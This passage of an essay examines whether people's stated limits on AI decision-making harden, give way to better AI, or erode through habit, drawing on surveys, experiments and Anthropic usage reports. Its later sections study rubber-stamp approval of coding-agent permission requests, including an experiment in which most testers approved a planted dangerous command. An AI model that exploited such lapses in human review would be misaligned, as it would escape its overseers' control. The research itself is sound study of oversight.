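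Learning from personal use how far to trust AI can't explain most of the Swiss shift, since more than half of the second sample had never tried ChatGPT. Acceptance also fell least among people with university degrees, who Baumann and colleagues suggest may be more familiar with the technology. If seeing errors first-hand were the main cause, one might expect acceptance to fall most in the most familiar group. Comparing users with non-users would test this better, but the paper reports ChatGPT use only for the whole sample.

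Baumann and colleagues give more weight to the media. The share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled over the period, and they think that stories about invented facts, bias and other failures probably made readers more sceptical. Differences between French and German coverage could also explain part of the gap between the language regions. They measured the amount of coverage but didn't analyse its content, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess. If it is right, the hardening is less secure than it looks, because more favourable coverage could reverse it.

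Another possibility is that people don't form a limit until AI becomes a real option. Maya had no reason to have a rule about agents and blood-pressure tablets before an agent offered to move a dose. Many Swiss respondents in early 2022 may likewise have been reacting for the first time to something they had never considered. By 2023 they better understood what they were being offered, and some objected. In that case, the surveys recorded people forming limits more than tightening existing ones.

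The Swiss answers offer only slight support for the idea that many people formed their first opinion between the surveys. "Don't know" answers about acceptability fell from 1.9% to 0.7%, but neutral answers, which might have been expected to fall too, barely changed, going from 15.1% to 15.7%. But people often choose a definite answer to a question they have hardly thought about, so some of the apparent acceptance in 2022 may never have been firm.

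The last explanation is a backlash against AI in general. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47%. Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20%. Among all adults, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

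Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who thought AI performs worse than humans fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most Americans can apparently come to rate AI's abilities more highly without viewing AI more favorably overall. A backlash of this kind could make someone refuse an AI diagnosis because she distrusts the company behind it, even if she accepts that the diagnosis would be accurate. Making the system more accurate wouldn't change her mind, but she might accept the diagnosis if the company were more trustworthy.

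In 2023, 40% of Americans already thought AI did more harm than good, so the 2026 figure is a return to an earlier level after a period of improvement, rather than part of a steady rise. Comparing only 2023 with 2025 would have suggested that people were becoming more favorable to AI. Two-date comparisons, such as the Swiss and Pew ones, can't distinguish a lasting change from a swing of this kind.

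### Opinions, behaviour and agents

All the evidence that limits harden is about the limits people state, and their behaviour has often moved the other way. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (August 2026) reported that 20% of employed adults use AI for at least one task they had previously handed to a coworker or contractor. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found from chat records that users shared personal data more often over time, and that conversations in which they followed a suggestion the chatbot had initiated became four times as common. The rise in sharing contrasts with the falling willingness to disclose information in the WRKdefined summary, though the two sources describe different people.

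More use of AI doesn't by itself show that people have abandoned a limit. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Most of them may still be asking for information or advice, which they can take to a doctor. They can do that and still refuse to let AI decide on a treatment. They would be crossing that limit if they started or stopped treatment on the chatbot's word alone. The Epoch AI figure has a similar weakness, since nobody knows how many of those workers had ever said that a person should do the task.

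The surveys also provide little evidence about AI that can act. Baumann and colleagues finished their survey in August 2023 and gave respondents examples of AI such as Alexa, self-driving cars and shopping recommendations. The Leibniz panel ended in July 2025 and concentrated on chatbots and writing. Pew's 2026 survey is recent, but it covers doctors' use of AI, where the patient neither gets the convenience of delegating nor has to keep approving an agent's actions.

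Wheeler and colleagues did ask about agents in 2026, but only once and about hypothetical tasks. They call for studies that follow users through successful delegation, failures and changes in trust to see whether the users' limits stay the same. Maya's refusal would test this view much more rigorously if her agent had already handled a hundred smaller tasks without a mistake.

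## The view that limits fall when AI proves better at the task

On this view, most people who keep a decision from AI do so because they think a person would make it better, and they will move the limit when they no longer think so. If Maya refuses because she doubts her agent, a hundred tasks without a mistake should weaken her refusal. The view is easier to test than most claims about limits, because researchers can tell people that an AI performs better, keep everything else the same, and see whether more of them accept it.

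### Early experiments with algorithms

Psychologists compared human judgement with mechanical rules long before modern AI. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and showed that algorithms did better than people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people so often chose human forecasters despite such evidence. They cite Meehl's review and later work, including an analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

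"Algorithm Aversion" (2015) reports five experiments that varied what people had seen of a statistical model's predictions and a human's. In the first, participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done. Beforehand, they saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, by themselves, by both or by neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the humans in every experiment, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

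Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes. A driver who picks a slow route will probably shrug it off, but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same error. This is a problem for the view that limits fall when AI proves better, because even a better system makes mistakes, and anyone who watches it for long enough will see them. If Maya's agent made three mistakes in a hundred tasks, she might trust it less than she did on the first day, even if she would have made ten herself.

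But participants who hadn't seen the model err were more willing to rely on it, so the others' reluctance was a judgement about its performance, though a poor one, and not an objection in principle to using a model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) studied decisions with far more moral weight than predicting a student's grades, because lives or liberty were at stake. In one experiment, people rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The human scored 4.33 out of 5 and the program 2.80. Bigman and Gray found the same preference for humans in parole, medical and military decisions. Participants' belief that machines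 can neither fully think nor feel partly explained this preference.

In some of their experiments, Bigman and Gray told participants how the decision had turned out. People preferred a human to decide even when the machine's decision had turned out well, which suggests that they weren't simply expecting machines to decide badly. This is weaker evidence of a principled objection than it seems, because one good outcome doesn't show that the machine would do better than a person next time.

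The aversion shrank when the researchers gave the machine greater expertise and made this especially obvious. In *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, Dinerstein reports that participants chose an expert machine over an inexpert human, but chose the human when the two were equally expert. Even when the machine only advised a physician, at least a third wanted the physician to decide without it.

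### Imagining an AI that does the job better

Friis and Riley tested the view on the widest range of work, asking first about current AI and then about an imagined AI that is better and cheaper. Each of their 2,357 US participants rated 10 occupations drawn at random from a list of 940. Participants read a standard description of each job and said whether AI should assist with or fully automate its core tasks. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) reproduce this procedure in *Morally Repugnant AI?*.

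A majority supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with current AI and in 58.3% with the imagined advanced AI. Support for letting AI merely assist had little room to grow, rising from 94% with current AI to nearly 96% with the advanced version, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026).

Participants also completed a seven-item scale of moral repugnance, which asked, for example, whether they would feel betrayed to learn that someone was using AI in the job. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if its average score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. About 12% of occupations met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the research, lists the extremes:

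| Most repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) | Least repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

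Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and that only a narrow group of jobs is off-limits on principle. The near-doubling of support shows that performance matters a good deal, but the figures don't fully support either conclusion. With current AI, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When people imagined better and cheaper AI, nearly 42% still lacked it, including bakers, nuclear reactor operators and sports medicine physicians, so the improvement won over a majority for fewer than half of the occupations that had lacked one. If the 12% of occupations that people found clearly repugnant to automate all fall within that 42%, another 30%, or about 280 jobs, lacked majority support even though people didn't find automating them clearly repugnant. Perhaps people didn't believe in the imagined AI, worried about unemployment, or liked the idea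 of a human doing the job.

The 12% could also be too low. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the margin of error was wide, and a job that people found mildly repugnant could easily have been classed as ambivalent.

Counting occupations also hides much individual disagreement. An occupation counts as accepted whether 51% or 95% of its raters support automation, so acceptance in 58% of occupations doesn't mean that 58% of people support automation. Participants answered about better AI immediately after they answered about current AI, so some may have raised their rating because they thought a higher one was expected.

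Another difficulty is that people were judging whole jobs, usually other people's, while a reserved decision is often much narrower. A parishioner might let AI do the church accounts but not hear a confession. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks within a job but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture. Riley himself warns that people can easily be relaxed about automation while it is hypothetical and may be less comfortable when it happens.

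### Accuracy against the final say

Unlike surveys like this, choice experiments make people weigh better performance against other things they want. In December 2024, researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Michigan showed 3,000 US adults pairs of imaginary medical visits that used AI for diagnosis. The visits varied in six ways, including how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the system. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that accuracy mattered more to people than any other feature. An AI that performed at least as well as specialists raised the chance that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5%, compared with 18.4% for the presence of a clinician.

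These figures support the view, but they don't show that patients would give up their doctor for a more accurate machine. Both visits in each pair involved AI, so the experiment shows what makes one AI visit more attractive than another, not who would refuse AI altogether. Accuracy would probably have mattered less if the worst AI on offer had been nearly as good as a specialist, and the clinician might then have mattered most. The clinician's effect was still large, and the researchers found that many people were comfortable with AI as a tool but not as a standalone decision-maker.

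In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) compared how performance and having the final say affect people's choices. In three experiments with about 210 people each, participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Either could offer better or worse results, and either could leave the participant with the final say or decide for them. The expected return was 3% or 21% in the investment experiments, and the match with a potential partner was 75% or 95% accurate in the dating experiment.

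The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained. In each cell, the first figure is for when the algorithm offered the feature, and the second is for when the human did.

| Experiment | Better results | Keeping the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing imaginary money | 25.5% and 20.1% | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| Investing £1 from the researchers | 24.8% and 21.4% | 0.5% and 0.0% |
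| Choosing a date | 10.1% and 7.5% | 14.8% and 13.3% |

Who had the final say made no detectable difference when people invested real money, but it mattered more than accuracy when they imagined choosing a date. People slightly preferred the human to the algorithm in the dating experiment but showed no significant preference in either investment experiment. Schaap and colleagues argue that earlier research exaggerated algorithm aversion because it often gave people less information about the algorithm's abilities than about the human's.

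They attribute the contrast between money and dating to the kind of decision. Profit is an obvious measure of a good investment, whereas people disagree about what makes a good match and may feel that the choice reveals something about them. This explanation is plausible, but the benefits also differed in size. A 21% return is seven times a 3% return, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%. People might have cared more about having the final say in investing if the returns had been 9% and 11%. The real investment was also only £1, so people were giving up control of very little money.

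None of these experiments shows what happens after people have worked with an AI for some time. A longitudinal study of 875 store managers, which tracked what they chose to delegate to an AI system, comes closer. The researchers inferred each manager's willingness to delegate from the sequence of these choices, using a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. They found signs of polarisation. Managers who recognised the AI's capability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others reduced its involvement.

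Managers kept reassessing how well the AI performed. Each assessment changed how much they wanted to delegate, which in turn affected the next assessment. This fits the view that limits depend on judgements of competence, but it also shows why better AI might not persuade everyone to delegate more. A manager who stops delegating early has fewer chances to discover that she was wrong, or that the AI has improved. Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better. The reluctant ones could have been making a mistake, or good managers could have been better at getting results from the AI.

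### Refusals that look like principle

Limits on delegating end-of-life decisions seem likely to hold however much AI improves. Michael Laakasuo of the University of Turku and his colleagues gave people in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain stories about patients in a coma. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* reports that participants were less accepting of a decision to end life support when it came from an AI or a robot rather than a doctor. It made no difference whether the machine decided or only advised, whereas Bigman and Gray found that an advisory role made machines more acceptable.

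The difference between machine and doctor disappeared when the decision was to keep life support on, and also when the patient was awake and asked to die. People seem to have objected to a machine judging that someone else's life should end. A patient who asked to die had already made that judgement herself, which left less for the machine to decide. If people had objected to machines having any part in a death, the difference would have remained even when the patient asked to die.

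The researchers found that the gap arose at least partly because people thought AI was a less competent decision-maker. Participants also saw its ability to explain and justify its decisions as limited, so an AI that could explain its reasons convincingly might meet less resistance, even here.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a small study in Singapore, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people aged 40 and over train an AI agent to speak for them if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. The participants then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Human proxies, by comparison, misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research the paper cites. The two figures come from very different settings, and people who have just spent an hour explaining their values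 to an agent may be unusually inclined to agree with it. But six of the 15 had no one they trusted to act for them, so the alternative to the agent might be a stranger. Some participants still wanted a human to sign off on the agent's decisions.

*Delegating (or not) to machines*, by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, reports four studies of whether leaders would let an AI assistant talk to employees on their behalf. In the last study, 599 managers who believed they were leading a real online team chose how to collect its feedback on six topics. They chose the AI 71% of the time for operational topics such as deadlines, but only 31% of the time for sensitive ones such as bullying.

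When the researchers asked 206 managers why they wouldn't use an AI to gather feedback, the main reason was that talking to someone in person shows that you care. 52.9% mentioned this, and 28.2% mentioned keeping control. In another study, managers were willing to let a human assistant handle 48.8% of their routine communication and an AI 41.3%, although the researchers described both as trained to communicate well and without errors. So managers were reluctant to delegate this communication to anyone, and somewhat more reluctant to delegate it to an AI.

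Raveendhran and colleagues conclude that the resistance isn't due to technical limitations, but their second study makes this less clear. In it, 1,199 people saw an AI-written reply to an overwhelmed employee, which was either warm or efficient and distant. Those who saw the warm reply would use the AI 31.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the others. AI can be better or worse at writing warm messages, so willingness to delegate did depend on performance. But even those who saw the warm reply wanted to handle more than two-thirds of the communication themselves. An employee who knows that AI wrote her manager's sympathetic message may not feel cared for, however well it is written.

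People may also value making a decision regardless of its outcome. In a 2014 paper, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz reported that most participants in their laboratory experiment valued the right to make a decision beyond what it could earn them. The alternative was to leave the decision to another person. If the same holds when the alternative is an AI, people may not delegate to a system that is only slightly better than they are, because they would give up a right they value. The £1 investors showed no sign of valuing the final say in this way, but it only let them approve or abandon a trade that someone else had chosen.

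### Diagnosis and driving

Medical diagnosis seems to count against this view, because AI has become much better at it while people seem no more comfortable with its use. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Yet Pew found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in their own care in 2026, the same share as in 2022.

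But Pew surveyed people in June, four months before the study appeared, so their answers can't be a reaction to it. Many people may not have known about earlier progress either. In Gallup's surveys, Americans' opinion of AI's medical advice has improved only slightly since 2023. If most people haven't noticed that AI has improved, steady discomfort is roughly what this view would predict. In the choice experiment, by contrast, the researchers told participants how accurate each AI was, and accuracy mattered more than anything else. Bigman and Gray likewise found that a machine's expertise reduced people's aversion only when it was obvious.

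Supporters of this defence can explain away almost any result. If someone goes on refusing, they can always say that she hasn't heard how good AI is, or doesn't believe it. Pollsters could test the defence fairly cheaply by showing half of a sample the results of the Microsoft study before asking Pew's question. If discomfort hardly fell among those who believed the results, most of it would have to come from something other than doubt about accuracy.

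People can ride in driverless cars and see some of their performance for themselves, but the most useful evidence on attitudes to them is fairly old. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compared representative samples of 1,000 US adults from 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of driverless cars, autonomous surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. People who used ride-sharing apps were also more positive about driverless cars.

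Horowitz and colleagues suggest that someone who already lets a stranger drive her has less to give up. She only has to decide whether the machine drives well enough, while a person who always drives herself must also decide whether to give up driving. People were less supportive of AI that would directly affect their own lives, especially when it automated something they were used to operating themselves. So as machines get better at driving, passengers may accept them before drivers do. The ride-sharing result could have a simpler explanation, though, since people who try one new way of getting around may be more open to another.

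Few people in either sample could have ridden in a driverless car, so the study can't show whether a safe ride changes anyone's mind. Comparing today's riders with non-riders wouldn't help, because riders were already willing to ride. Researchers would need to offer rides to a random group and question everyone before and after. Beliefs about AI's performance have shifted a little, and Gallup found that they improved slightly more for driving than for medical or financial advice.

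### Whether "principle" means unanswered doubt

Someone who believes that most limits rest on competence could accept all the refusals above and still say that few of them are about principle. People may call something wrong when they mean that they don't trust it yet, and survey answers often look the same in both cases. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree with statements such as that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. It acknowledges that these questions are less suited to testing whether opposition depends on results, which would require varying the expected performance or harm to civilians. A person who expects such weapons to kill more civilians than human soldiers would could agree with every statement, then change her mind if the weapons killed fewer.

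*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to asking people directly. Its two studies covered four uses of AI, which most participants didn't oppose. But most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. We would expect that answer if their refusal were based on principle, although people aren't always good at predicting what would change their minds. Someone who sincerely says that nothing would persuade her to use an AI therapist might still try one late at night when nobody else is awake.

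The same research suggests that people's moral reactions to AI come first and their reasoning follows, which would be worse for the competence view. If so, a person who complains about accuracy may really be objecting on principle, and will find another complaint once the accuracy improves. Counts of the reasons people give, such as the doubts about reliability that Shao and colleagues recorded, would then overstate how many refusals better AI could remove. Friis and Riley's method is less vulnerable to this problem because it asks people what they would accept rather than why they refuse. By their figures, better AI would win majority support for many, though fewer than half, of the occupations that lack it today.

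Some refusals don't fit either label, because a human being is part of what people want. Cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century, and people still watch athletics. People may also want sympathy to come from a human manager and a blessing from a human priest. One could call these refusals principled, as Friis and Riley do for clergy and athletes, or say that AI can't perform the task because having a person do it is part of the task. Either way, making AI more accurate wouldn't remove the objection. These limits could still move if people's expectations changed, for instance if employees came to see a kind message from their manager's AI as a normal way of showing concern.

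## The view that limits give way to convenience and habit

In Ohio State University's January 2026 poll of 1,007 US adults, openness to AI in people's own care was down to 42%, but about half had used AI for important health decisions without consulting a doctor. At least some of those who did not say they were open to AI must therefore have used it this way.

People who believe that convenience weakens limits think that what someone says about AI matters less than what she does when she has a rash and can't see a doctor for nine days. She may ask an AI, get a sensible answer, and ask again the next time, without ever deciding that AI should make medical decisions.

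But the poll doesn't show that anyone broke their own rule. People may object to a hospital's AI but not to a chatbot they choose to open, and some may have used the chatbot only for information.

### From asking to rubber-stamping

The argument needs a path from harmless questions to a lost limit. It has five steps, which could look like this for Maya:

| What changes | Maya's medication schedule |
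|---|---|
| AI informs | She asks the agent what last night's readings mean |
| Its suggestion becomes the default | It suggests an evening dose, and she agrees unless something looks wrong |
| Approval becomes routine | It proposes each change, and she taps to approve |
| The skill to decide alone fades | She could no longer say which change she would make without it |
| The final say becomes nominal | She can still refuse a change, but never has a reason to |

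Maya never has to give up her rule that medical decisions are hers, and the agent doesn't have to improve. The argument therefore differs from the view that people drop their limits when AI proves competent.

The evidence for each step comes from different people doing different tasks, from solving fraction problems to writing software. So even if every step is common, the evidence doesn't show how many people go through all five.

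### When a suggestion becomes the default

Asking AI about health is already ordinary, and Pew Research Center found that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* cites Anthropic's finding that 27% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance were about health and wellness, and 26% were about careers. Some people asked about medication dosages, which is close to the decision Maya wanted to keep.

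Some also told Claude that they couldn't afford professional help. They had no doctor or adviser to replace, so "convenience" doesn't describe their situation. A designer doing unfamiliar work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) was in a similar position. The designer was the participant least comfortable with delegating to AI, but did it anyway: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A revealed limit includes whatever people let AI do because they have no better option, so it can make them look more willing to delegate than they are.

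A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how readily people act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

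The researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution. They used AI to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice. In surveys, by contrast, people tend to set stricter limits as the stakes rise.

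But the stakes were mostly modest, since few participants brought a very serious problem. The researchers also relied on people's own reports, and someone who went for one walk could say she had followed the advice. The high figure for the hobby group suggests that many people say they followed a chatbot's advice whatever it was about. More experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, as the habit view predicts, but they may have been more receptive to begin with, and the researchers couldn't observe a habit forming in one conversation.

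Following advice is also not the same as delegating. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts letting an AI's output stand without revision as delegation, so by its definition anyone who does exactly what a chatbot suggests has delegated. This seems too broad, because a person who thinks hard about good advice and agrees with it won't revise it either. To tell whether she kept the decision, we would need to know whether she would have rejected bad advice.

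Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this by making a chatbot give wrong answers. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

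Participants could ask the chatbot about each puzzle as much as they liked and give any answer they wanted. The chatbot gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to the others. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

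The later experiments tested whether time pressure would make this worse, and whether money and feedback would make it better:

| Experiment | Condition | Followed the wrong answer after consulting the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | No time limit, no feedback | 79.8% |
| Second (485 people) | No time limit | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third (450 people) | No payment for accuracy, no feedback | 80.0% |
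| Third | Payment for accuracy and immediate feedback | 57.7% |

Time pressure made no reliable difference. Paying people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and giving them feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers they rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still accepted most of them. Since the same people got both, the experiment can't show which helped.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached its wrong answer on their own. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. A wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, to 31.5%, and a right one raised it to 71.0%. Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

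Puzzles are also very different from the decisions people reserve for themselves. People don't have principles about who should work out the price of a ball, so participants crossed no limit by copying the answer. The third experiment gives some reason to think that Maya would check more carefully when her health was at stake, but its participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. Maya might not find out for months whether an evening dose was a good idea, and a person who has chosen a career on a chatbot's advice may never learn how the alternative would have gone.

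### Approving what an agent does

A person still has to act on a chatbot's advice, but an agent can act by itself, so its user may end up only pressing a button. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or take some other action. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests without really reviewing each one.

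A high approval rate doesn't prove that limits give way to convenience and habit, because most of the requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. They seem to care more about what the agent is going to do than about each command it uses. If so, many programmers still have the final say, but only over the decisions they think are worth their attention.

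Many users have also reduced the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed practically anything. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

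A user who clicks "don't ask again" is changing her limit deliberately, but the click also covers commands she hasn't seen yet, and after a few weeks she may have forgotten doing so. If on a busy morning Maya allowed all changes "under an hour", she might be surprised in March to find that five small changes had moved her tablets from breakfast to lunch.

The best reply to the habit view is that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic's earlier study of usage logs found that they let Claude Code run without approval more often but also interrupt it more. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this reply, because a user who stops the agent out of impatience hasn't necessarily checked its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, which looks like supervision.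 Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because less went wrong. The decline fits the view that limits follow performance at least as well as the view that they give way to habit.

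How long people let the agent work is better evidence for habit. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs, those in the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. But the typical run stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

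Software is also unusually easy to supervise without checking each step, as Anthropic points out. A programmer can test whether the finished program works without reviewing any of the AI's commands. Maya has no such test for a medication schedule, so if she stopped checking the individual changes, she would have few other ways to supervise the AI.

Growing familiarity can also change what people say, not just what they do. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that helps organisers with scheduling and emails. Participants rated their comfort with letting AI do the planning at about 5 out of 7 before using the system and about 6.5 afterwards. Their comfort with letting it write emails to clear up a misunderstanding or a missing detail didn't change significantly. These users knew they had become more comfortable, so they had changed their minds rather than drifted without noticing, and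 only for some tasks.

### Whether people lose the skill to decide alone

A person who stops making a certain kind of decision also stops practising it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of this in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants solved a series of problems alone, while others could get the correct answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

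| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

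The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI, so more of them would have remained. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

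How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly got answers from it directly, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who got answers directly may have been less interested in the task from the start.

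A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the participants with AI had either missed some practice or lost some willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to answers that take seconds, working alone feels harder. Each problem they hand over would then make the next one seem more tedious, so they would want to hand over more. Another participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* described something like this: "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

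The researchers tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect could have disappeared by the next morning, or it could build up over months of use. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who perform endoscopies made less accurate unaided diagnoses after repeatedly relying on AI. That research is closer to the decisions people want to reserve for humans, but it is observational, so some other change in the doctors' work may explain the decline.

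It isn't obvious what Maya has to lose. She probably never knew how to set her own medication schedule, because her doctor did it. She could lose her sense of when a suggestion looks odd, or her habit of calling the doctor when it does, but a test with fractions can't measure either.

### Keeping a final say without using it

Anthropic ran the most direct test of whether people who approve an agent's actions review them. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in an artificial environment, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

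Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This looks like habit, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. Habit formed during the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five out of six even early on. Some may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. Others may not have cared, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose.

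The decline was also far too fast for anyone to have lost a skill. At the end of the session, the testers presumably still knew what a dangerous command looked like, but they had stopped checking for one. So boredom alone can leave people with a final say in name only. Skill would matter more for recovery, because a bored reviewer can start paying attention again after a scare, but a reviewer who no longer understands the work can't do much even when she is paying attention.

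People may also approve what AI proposes because they think its judgement is better than theirs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. The workplace research company Charter found that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a senior person to check what AI recommends, because about a third of the people most likely to have the final say doubt that they would improve on the AI's answer.

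Still, the survey measured what people say about trust, not whether they follow AI when a decision matters. An executive can trust AI's judgement in general and still overrule it on a merger. Some of these executives may also be right to trust AI, in which case deferring to it would be reasonable rather than a bad habit. Charter's Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, offers an explanation closer to convenience. He says executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and AI helps them look as if they can.

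AI companies can also shift people's limits by changing the defaults. Anthropic cited its experiment as a reason to ask users for approval less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans started in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Users who had chosen a different default could keep it. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so the change may well have made most users safer.

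It also means that many people stopped approving individual actions because a company changed a setting, whether or not they agreed with the change. Anthropic had evidence that they were barely reviewing those actions anyway. A user who had been reading every request could switch back, but she would have to notice the change and care enough to reverse it, so the more convenient option was now the one with less human review.

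### Following the same people for a year

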